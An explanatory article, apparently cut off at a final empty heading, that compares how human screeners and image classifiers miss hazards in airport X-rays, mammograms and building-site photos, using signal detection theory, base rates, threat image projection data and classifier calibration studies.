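# Human and AI image classification for detecting hazards: how their errors differ and when combining them helps

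## Detecting a rare hazard: hits, false alarms and base rates

Hazard detection from images means searching a long series of pictures, nearly all of them harmless, for the few that show something dangerous. Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for explosives and guns. Radiologists search mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for tumours, guards watch camera feeds for weapons, and fire services watch hillsides for smoke. Image-recognition software now does much of the same searching, in place of a person or alongside one. Both people and software make mistakes, and the benefit of using them together depends on how often they make mistakes on the same images. Measuring this requires a way of describing mistakes that applies to both.

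### The four outcomes

A human or machine observer looks at an image and either flags it as hazardous or lets it pass. Flagging an image that contains a hazard is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless image is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection.

Two rates summarise these outcomes. The hit rate is the share of hazard images that the observer flags; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that the observer flags. As Landy notes in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, doctors call the hit rate sensitivity and, instead of the false alarm rate, use specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears. The hit rate and false alarm rate have different denominators. A false alarm rate of 9% means that the observer flags 9% of harmless images, not that 9% of the alarms are false.

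The share of flagged images that do contain a hazard is a separate quantity, the predictive value of an alarm. It depends on both rates and also on the base rate, which is the share of all images that contain a hazard (vision researchers call it prevalence). With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate:

predictive value = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave airport screeners an explosives detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. In their test, 4.2% of the images contained an explosive. If this detector examined 10,000 images at the same base rate, 420 would contain explosives, and it would flag 315 of those and miss 105. It would also flag 862 of the 9,580 harmless images, so 27% of its 1,177 alarms would be real.

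The detector classifies 9,033 images correctly, or 90%. A detector that never flagged anything would miss every bomb but still classify 9,580 images correctly, or 95.8%.

If hazards become rarer, almost all of the detector's alarms can be false even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, ten million images contain 1,000 hazards. The detector finds 750 of them and raises about 900,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,200 is real. Its accuracy still rises slightly, to 91%.

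Hazards are normally this rare at airport checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, stopped 6,678 firearms among 904 million passengers in 2024, or about one for every 135,000 people, according to its *2024 Year in Review* (2025). That counts only the guns that officers found, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. Huegli and colleagues explain that screeners see threats far more often than this because airports raise the rate to about 2–4% by projecting stored X-ray images of prohibited articles onto images of real bags and by sending testers through with simulated weapons.

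Cancer is much more common in breast screening than guns are at checkpoints, but most screening alarms are false too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in the German screening programme, where radiologists had AI support for some women and not for others. Out of every 1,000 women, the radiologists recalled 41.9 for further tests and diagnosed cancer in 6.2, so about 15% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Predictive value is fairly easy to measure in working programmes like this one, because somebody follows up each alarm. The hit rate is much harder to measure, because nobody opens the bags that pass, and a tumour that the radiologists missed is found only later, if at all.

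### Evidence and the criterion

A hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9% both depend on how well the detector distinguishes hazardous images from harmless ones and how readily it raises an alarm. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, separates these two factors.

Signal detection theory assumes that an observer reduces each image to a single number, the strength of the evidence for a hazard. Hazardous images give higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary for both hazardous and harmless images. A tangle of charger cables can look like a detonator, and a bomb lying edge-on may look harmless. Plotting how often each number occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless images and one for hazardous images. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion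 is the amount of evidence the observer requires before flagging an image. Because the curves overlap, no criterion classifies every image correctly. Lowering it catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

Anyone who knows the two rates can recover d′ from them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the explosives detector this gives 0.67 − (−1.34), or about 2.0.

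Observers with very different hit and false-alarm rates can share that d′ value. In an encyclopedia article on *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares two people taking a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, and they differ only in their criterion, which is one standard deviation lower for the second person. If they searched bags with the same rates, the first would miss eight times as many bombs as the second, and the second would stop half of all harmless passengers. The table compares both with the explosives detector, for 10,000 images of which 420 contain a hazard.

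| Observer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hazards missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient observer | 98% | 50% | 8 | 4,790 | 8% | 52% |
| Balanced observer | 84% | 16% | 67 | 1,533 | 19% | 84% |
| Explosives detector | 75% | 9% | 105 | 862 | 27% | 90% |
| Detector that never alarms | 0% | 0% | 420 | 0 | no alarms | 95.8% |

Accuracy and the number of missed hazards both increase with every row because there are 23 harmless images for each hazardous one. Cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds almost a full point to accuracy, while raising the hit rate by one point adds about 0.04 points. Accuracy at low base rates therefore depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. This makes it a poor measure for hazards, so reports on a detector should give its misses and false alarms separately, along with the base rate.

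Where the criterion ought to lie is partly a question of costs. Landy derives the rule for an observer who wants the best average outcome. Such an observer flags an image when the evidence is likelier to come from a hazardous image than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 4.2%, the first term is about 23. An observer with a d′ of 2.0 who treats the two errors as equally bad should therefore be very strict, flagging only 0.5% of harmless images and missing 71% of hazards. This observer would be right 96.5% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with a d′ of 2.0. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same observer, still treating the two errors as equally bad, would catch fewer than one in 6,000 hazards.

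No sensible airport would work that way, since a false alarm leads to a bag search and a miss may lead to the loss of an aircraft. Landy observes that this puts baggage screeners and radiologists in a difficult position, because the rarity of the hazard is a reason for a strict criterion and the harm from a miss is a reason for a lenient one. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given setting to be the right one. The explosives detector's setting suits an operator who thinks a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm if the base rate is 4.2%, or about 5,100 times as bad if it is 1 in 10,000.

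The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an observer's hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves through its whole range. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* describes how to construct it. Each setting of the criterion gives one point, and a line through the points forms the curve. It runs from the corner where the observer flags nothing to the corner where the observer flags everything. The more it bows upwards in between, the better the observer's discriminability. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Engineers who build image classifiers rely heavily on this number. It doesn't depend on any one criterion, but it leaves out the base rate. A d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an area of about 0.92, but when the hazard is rare, only one in 1,200 alarms from a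 detector with that area may be real.

There is a complication for baggage in particular. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that they are not. They had 31 airport security officers search X-ray images under normal instructions and under instructions to flag more readily. Ideally d′ would have stayed the same, since only the criterion had moved. It fell. In a second experiment, 124 officers rated how confident they were in each decision, and from these ratings the researchers estimated that the evidence from harmless bags is only about half as spread out as the evidence from bags with a prohibited item. A likely explanation is that some prohibited items are easy to see and others very hard. Sterchi and colleagues recommend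 reporting a corrected measure, d_a, as well:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The term s is the ratio of the two widths, which they suggest setting at 0.5. With this correction, the first three observers in the table no longer score the same but get about 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7, with the lenient observer scoring highest. So a person and a machine that use very different criteria may have the same d′ without being equally good at the task.

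### Image classifiers and their confidence scores

An image classifier is a program that scores a whole image on each category it has learned, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". An object detector draws a box around each item it finds and labels the box with a category and a score. To get a yes or no for the whole image, an operator can flag any image in which at least one box scores high enough. A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction in ordinary language, and outputs text.

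Most automated systems for baggage X-rays have been object detectors. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that these work well for the categories their designers chose in advance but poorly for new kinds of contraband. They trained a vision-language model on 52,124 captioned X-ray images covering 28 categories of item, from folding knives to grenades. It can classify what is in a bag, locate it and answer questions about it. The distinction between object detectors and vision-language models is becoming less clear, though. *DERA* (2026), another paper on prohibited items, discusses object detectors such as Grounding DINO, which search an image for whatever category the user types in.

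A classifier or object detector attaches a confidence score to its answer, usually a number between 0 and 1. In signal detection theory, this score corresponds to the evidence, and the threshold above which the system raises an alarm is the criterion. A manufacturer's quoted hit rate is therefore one point on a curve, and the operator can usually move to another point by changing the threshold. People also have graded evidence, which researchers estimate by asking them how sure they are.

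A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a hazard only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system that is well calibrated at one base rate can be poorly calibrated at another. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the images contain a hazard. If it is then used on a stream of otherwise similar images with a base rate of 4.2%, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 28% chance of a hazard. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 1,100.

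### Putting a person and a machine together

An organisation can combine a human observer and a machine in three ways. It can collect a separate judgement from each and merge the two by a fixed rule, such as flagging any image that either one flags. It can show the person the machine's answer and let the person decide. Or it can divide the images, so that the machine decides some and passes the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral.

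Whether combining a human with a machine counts as a success depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the human with the machine does better than the human alone, from complementarity, which it calls synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. In one experiment it cites, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people advised by the software 69%. This was augmentation without complementarity, and on accuracy alone it would have been better to leave the job to the software. On average, across the experiments the paper collected, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the person or the machine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer and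 almost entirely different set of studies. Augmentation may still be the right goal where the law or safety rules require a person to make the decision.

Complementarity also depends on how one counts errors. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out a standard formal version, which compares the team's average loss with that of its better member. Someone has to choose how much loss to assign to each kind of error. Suppose the explosives detector is the better member, and adding a screener catches ten more bombs per 10,000 bags but causes 500 more false alarms. The team is then almost five percentage points less accurate than the detector, but it still performs better overall if a missed bomb is more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary bag search.

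## How human observers miss hazards

Observers search a cluttered X-ray image by moving their eyes from place to place, because they can't take it all in at a glance. At each stop, they have to recognise what is there, decide whether it looks dangerous enough to report, and either look elsewhere or end the search. They can miss a hazard at any of these steps. They may never look at it, look at it without recognising it, notice something suspicious but judge the evidence too weak, or stop searching too soon.

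Some misses have little to do with the image. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) note that people searching for a clearly visible letter T among Ls miss it 5–10% of the time, and that missing it once tends not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. *Errors in visual search* (2024) concludes that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random, whereas people tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. A second look, by the same person or someone else, should therefore recover many of the random misses but fewer of the faint targets.

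### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, which vision researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like airport X-rays, for as long as they liked, and told them whether their answers were right. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

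Wolfe's team proposed that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers leads people to end their searches progressively sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. In 2007 they had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave half of them an extra key for correcting their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of the tools when 50% of searches contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. In a group of ten, the rise from 4% to 10% was too small to distinguish from chance.

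Slips of this kind are likely in a task that takes less than three seconds per picture. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained radiologists' misses. A later hospital experiment suggests that it explains some of them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

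The comparison is imperfect because the base rate was not the only difference. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this would have made them less motivated, if anything, but people can also be more thorough when they know they are being tested.

### Why rarity causes misses

Most experiments find that when targets are rare, people make both fewer hits and fewer false alarms. This suggests that they apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target, rather than becoming worse at telling targets from non-targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low base rate (1–30%) and one near 50%. At the low base rate, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Discriminability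 (d′) did not change reliably, with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their criterion shifted.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, which often happens when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they were right. Such feedback mostly confirms that they were right to say "nothing here", which reinforces the impression that targets are rare. Many working observers get little immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect.

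A change of criterion alone explains the mammography results less well. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Their d′, calculated from their hit and false alarm rates, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. They may therefore also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

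The usual d′ can be misleading for baggage screening, as Sterchi and colleagues found. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had 71 professional screeners take an hour-long test twice, once with threats in half the images and once with threats in one image out of eight. When threats were rarer, the screeners had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they decided faster. Their d′ also rose, which would mean that they became better at telling threats from harmless bags, but Buser finds that implausible. A change of criterion can account for the results if the evidence from harmless bags is about 0.65 times as spread out as the evidence from bags with threats. Earlier studies of X-ray screening had found a ratio of about 0.6, and Buser considers the corrected measure, d_a, more valid than d′ for this task.

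Rarity also affects when people stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the time people took to declare an image empty changed with how often targets appeared. They concluded that observers use one criterion to judge each item they look at and a separate threshold for giving up. Eye-tracking research fits this account. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Early stopping may matter less on camera feeds, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the low prevalence effect in moving displays to the amount of evidence people require.

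### Attempts to reduce the effect

Warnings do not prevent the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff told everyone in their experiment that targets would be rare and that they should resist automatic "nothing here" answers, but those without the correction key still missed 31% of targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was inserting short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. This change also raised the false alarm rate.

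Airport screeners also respond to bursts. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which they searched five sets of X-rayed bags, with many weapons only in the fourth set. They performed better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were scarce again.

Other researchers have tried to change what people believe about their own errors. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made observers so ready to report a target that the usual effect reversed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that false feedback and motivation both helped. However, an employer would struggle to deceive its staff this way for long. There may also be simpler ways to catch more hazards, such as having two people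 screen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are test images with a known target, did not improve sensitivity over two-person screening.

When hazards are rare, the main effect is that people need stronger evidence before they report one, so a remedy that makes them more lenient will usually cause more false alarms. This tradeoff is harder to accept in breast screening, where every false alarm means further tests for a healthy woman, than at an airport, where it means a bag search.

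### Second hazards and unrecognised ones

Finding one hazard can cause an observer to miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. People may stop searching once they have found something, or the first find may use up attention they need for the rest of the image. The miss matters less in baggage screening if the first find leads to a thorough hand search of the bag.

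Radiologists also miss incidental findings, such as signs of pneumonia on a scan for lung cancer. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* (Rubtsova and Gorbunova, 2022) defines these findings as potentially significant items that were not the main object of the search.

Observers can also look straight at a hazard and fail to recognise it. Evans and colleagues note that when radiologists find a breast cancer, they can often see it in retrospect on the woman's previous mammogram. The earlier reader either never noticed the tumour or saw it and took it for something harmless. Estimates of how often this happens range from 10% to 35%, partly because reviewers judge the old image differently when they know a cancer appeared later.

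Baggage screeners have to learn to recognise even ordinary objects, because these can look quite different in an X-ray image. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) explains that the colours in the image stand for density, with metal in blue and organic material in orange, and that almost everything is partly transparent.

### Time on task, breaks and experience

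European Union rules allow a screener to inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, followed by a 10-minute break or a different job at the checkpoint. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch a screen for occasional signals and often start to miss more after 15 to 20 minutes. Those results may not apply to baggage screeners, who have to make a decision about every image, whereas in the studies a moment's distraction can be enough to miss a signal.

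In Buser's hour-long test, some of the 71 screeners took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes and the rest worked straight through. Discriminability did not fall over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it, but screeners without breaks reported more distress. After the first 20 minutes, the criterion became stricter when threats were rare and more lenient when they were common, then stayed steady. This shift looks more like screeners learning the base rate than getting tired.

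Buser also ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired. On average they stopped after about 35 minutes. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they were inspecting images at a fast pace. Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found a similar pattern in airport sessions of up to 30 minutes, where the hit rate fell by 2 percentage points, and only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute. Buser's screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, which again suggests a stricter criterion. But tired screeners were free to stop, so the study provides little evidence about how they would perform if an employer required a full hour.

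In the field study, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time on task, pace, time of day and the number of days since the study began together accounted for 1.8%. Employers therefore have good reason to find out which screeners need more training, but genuine threats are too rare to use for this.

### Threat image projection

Many airports counter this with threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored images of weapons and bombs to the images of real bags, usually 1–4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If not, the bag goes for further inspection. TIP raises the base rate, gives screeners feedback and records how many of the projected threats each one finds.

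A base rate of 1–4% is still low. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of the tools at a similar prevalence of 2%, so TIP probably weakens the low-prevalence effect without removing it. The images also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without being good at finding weapons.

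Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well TIP measures individual screeners. They analysed 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years from July 2015. An event is one projected threat, which the screener either finds or misses. A score based on few events depends heavily on luck. If a screener's true hit rate is 80%, the score from 100 events will usually fall between 72% and 88% by chance alone, even if all the images are equally difficult.

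The researchers measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They randomly split each screener's events into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other, repeating this 10,000 times. Reliability grew with the number of events just as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a set of events has reliability r, a set k times as large has a reliability of:

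kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table shows how many events per screener the airport needed to reach different levels of reliability. In the first half-year, for example, it needed 93 events for a reliability of 0.7 and nearly four times as many for 0.9.

| Period | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
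| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups of screeners. For decisions with consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average screener saw 345 events in half a year, which is usually enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9. At this airport's projection rate of 2.9%, seeing that many events means inspecting about 12,000 bags. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners saw too few events even for 0.8.

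The requirement grew because scores went up. As the average hit rate approached and then passed 90%, screeners' scores bunched near the top of the scale, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. It is unclear from the study whether they improved through experience and training or came to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average gets close to 90%.

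Screeners with higher TIP scores also tend to find more real threats. The airport ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and the researchers compared 1,184 of these tests with the TIP records. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items overall, which was lower than their TIP hit rate, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

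The system also recorded no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A screener may therefore get a high TIP score by being good at telling threats from harmless items or by flagging more bags. An airport that rewards high scores could get more bag searches without its screeners becoming any better at telling the two apart.

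### Unfamiliar hazards

Human performance varies from person to person and moment to moment, and it gets worse when hazards are rare or observers must work quickly. A common argument for still involving people is that they can recognise an unfamiliar danger from its context, even if nobody has told them to look for it. Some evidence supports this, but most of it is indirect.

In the covert tests, screeners found most of the real items that auditors brought. Those items belonged to the same categories as the stored TIP images, so the tests show only that people can recognise new examples of familiar kinds. In the 2021 work on "targetless" training, people became better at screening baggage after practising search without set targets, so some of the skill does not depend on having studied particular weapons.

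Other evidence points the opposite way. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of these items each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players found them only 27% of the time. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. The players were not professional screeners, and their misses had no real consequences. Still, the game had asked them to find these rare items, whereas a weapon new to every screener would be rarer still and on no list of items to look for.

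Telling screeners about a new threat may not be enough either. Buser told the screeners the base rate before each test, but their criterion still took about 20 minutes of searching to adjust. If expectations about particular weapons also come mainly from experience, a written warning will help less than a few realistic examples.

None of these studies tested professionals on a kind of danger entirely new to them. An airport could do this by temporarily leaving one category of threat out of its training and TIP images and including it in covert tests.

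## How image classifiers miss hazards

Most of the hazards that image classifiers miss are missed because of their training. A classifier may have learned the wrong cue, or its training images may not have included the hazard or the conditions in which it appears. It can also confuse a hazard with a harmless object, and it can make any of these mistakes with high confidence. Unlike people, classifiers process the whole of every image, so they do not miss hazards by looking elsewhere or stopping too soon. However, some shrink the image first, which can erase small details.

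### From pixels to a score

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers, each combining the outputs of the one before. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger patterns such as the outline of a pistol. The last layer multiplies the strength of each of these features (x) by a weight (w), and adds up the results and a constant (c):

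s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

A second formula turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Engineers collect thousands of labelled images, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights in every layer to bring the scores closer to the labels. Training increases the influence of any feature that helps predict the labels, whether it is part of the hazard or just tends to appear alongside it.

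A vision-language model converts the image into numbers and feeds them, with the user's question, into a language model. The language model then calculates a probability for each possible next word. If the only permitted answers are "hazard" and "safe", the ratio of their probabilities serves as a hazard score.

### Cues that accompany the hazard

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label without being part of the hazard. A well-known example is the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting this tube, which shows up on the X-ray, so many training images labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 3 to the visible edge of the collapsed lung and 3 to the drain, with a constant of −4. An image showing both scores 0.88, while an image showing only the collapsed lung scores 0.27. At a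 threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss the patient without a drain, whose doctors may not yet know about the collapse.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier that performed much better on images with drains than on images without. Its areas under the ROC curve were 0.940 and 0.770 (d′ of about 2.2 and 1.0). Their own classifier, built on the medical vision-language model MedCLIP, had a much smaller gap, with areas of 0.840 and 0.812. The size of that gap is uncertain because software had labelled the drains in the images without collapsed lungs, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

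One remedy is to break the link between the cue and the hazard in the training data. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that edits real chest X-rays. Training classifiers on a mix of original and edited images made them rely less on shortcuts and detect disease better in two outside collections of X-rays.

### New cameras, sites and seasons

A classifier's weights are fitted to its training images. A new scanner can change the contrast and noise in every image, and a change of season can alter the light and background. The classifier then computes different feature values, even if the hazard looks the same to a person. The problem is worse when the classifier relies on shortcuts, because a cue that predicted the hazard at one site may not predict it at another.

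Pedersen and colleagues also trained their classifier on X-rays from a Spanish hospital that used two makes of machine. The two makes supplied about equal numbers of training images, but 219 of the 248 collapsed lungs came from Philips machines. A classifier could therefore improve its results by recognising the make of machine. The area under the ROC curve on the test images was 0.875 overall, but 0.801 for Philips images alone and 0.852 for the other make alone.

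The overall figure can exceed both because the area is the chance that a random hazardous image scores higher than a random harmless one, and some of those pairs come from different machines. The numbers of images imply that a Philips image with a collapsed lung scored higher than a harmless image from the other make at least 94% of the time, but higher than a harmless Philips image only 80% of the time. If the hospital switched entirely to Philips machines, the area might fall to about 0.80 without any change to the software. These figures are rough, since the test set had only 82 collapsed lungs and the patients sent to each machine may have differed.

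The accuracy of vision-language models on building-site photographs varies from month to month. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 3,000 photographs from inspections at over 50 construction locations between July and November 2025, asking them to pick the main hazard from four options. GPT-4o's monthly accuracy ranged from 27.3% to 40.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46.4% in July, 54.6% in October and 47.3% in November. October had only 66 questions, so its peak could be due to chance, but monthly differences remained when the researchers compared only hazard categories that were stable over time. A site manager who tested a model for one month could easily misjudge its usual accuracy.

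### Hazards absent from training

A conventional classifier has outputs only for the categories its designers chose. If a new kind of weapon resembles none of them, an object detector may draw no box around it. Adding a category takes time. Suppliers of baggage-screening software told the Swiss research centre CASRA that they need hundreds or thousands of images for each type of item (*Report on Commercial AI Systems*, 2023).

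Classifiers can also have trouble when a familiar object appears in an unusual position. *Chemist Eye*, a safety-monitoring system for laboratories where robots run experiments, must detect people who have collapsed. Its developers tried a detector that locates parts of the body, and counted a person as lying down if the torso was less than 45° from horizontal or the box around the person was wider than it was tall. The detector did well with people standing but had difficulty with people lying down, perhaps because most photographs show people upright. It averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 86.1% and 90.3% for two small vision-language models.

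Vision-language models can also search for hazards that nobody has listed. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a system that compares each frame from a car's front camera with a broad phrase such as "hazard on the road" and raises an alarm if the match is close enough. The developers tested the system on about 200 videos of unexpected events, such as a deer crossing the road. It needs no labelled examples of deer, but it depends on which scenes the model learned to associate with the word "hazard".

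### Clutter and look-alikes

In an X-ray image, a laptop lying over a knife changes the pattern the classifier receives from the knife. The suppliers CASRA surveyed said heavy overlap and some orientations made prohibited items harder to detect. Machines that take two views help, because an item hidden in one is often clear in the other, and 3D scanners help more. Harmless objects shaped like prohibited items cause false alarms. For instance, the long metal supports inside some bags can look like knives.

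Most of the suppliers that gave figures claimed hit rates above 80%, and often above 90%, with false alarm rates averaging below 5%. These figures date from 2021–2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Each company supplied its own, and the companies had not tested their products on the same items.

On building sites, image classifiers seem to struggle more with hazards that look alike than with rare ones. Cui and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions, taking the wrong options from groups of hazards that people often confuse, such as different scaffolding faults. Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, chose correctly for 48.7% of the images, where guessing would give 25%. Its average was 67.7% when each category counted equally, so it must have done worse on common categories than on rare ones. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. These scores suggest that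 rare hazards are not especially hard, although Cui and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that they are. The models generally did well on electrical and lifting hazards, which have distinctive equipment, and badly on scaffolding, where a small structural detail can separate a safe arrangement from a dangerous one.

### Confident errors

A classifier with several categories usually converts its raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

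share of category k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

If the raw scores for an image are 4 for "gun", 1 for "knife" and 0 for "harmless", the share for "gun" is 94%. If the image matches none of the categories well and the raw scores are −6, −9 and −10, the share for "gun" is still 94%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. An unfamiliar object can therefore get a very confident label. Training adds to the problem, since a classifier that already labels all its training images correctly can still reduce its measured error by pushing the shares closer to 0% or 100%.

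A classifier can have a high area under the ROC curve and still be poorly calibrated, because the area depends only on the order of the scores. Pedersen and colleagues trained three classifiers, two for collapsed lungs and one for enlarged hearts. Their areas were 0.84 to 0.91, yet all three were poorly calibrated. The worst calibrated was the Spanish one for collapsed lungs, which was trained on very few examples.

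Vision-language models can be overconfident too. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which such models rarely reported that a medical image was of poor quality, even when asked, and went on to give inaccurate diagnoses. In their own experiments, they asked four models factual questions about the subjects of photographs. They then tested whether the probability a model assigned to its answer could separate right answers from wrong ones when it had recognised the subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing scores 29.6, the probabilities scored 30.0, while a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity just before it answered scored 62.7. The models' internal activity therefore contained useful information about their reliability that the probabilities did not convey.

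People can also fool classifiers deliberately, by altering an object or image to exploit the features that the classifier has learned.

### What vision-language models have changed

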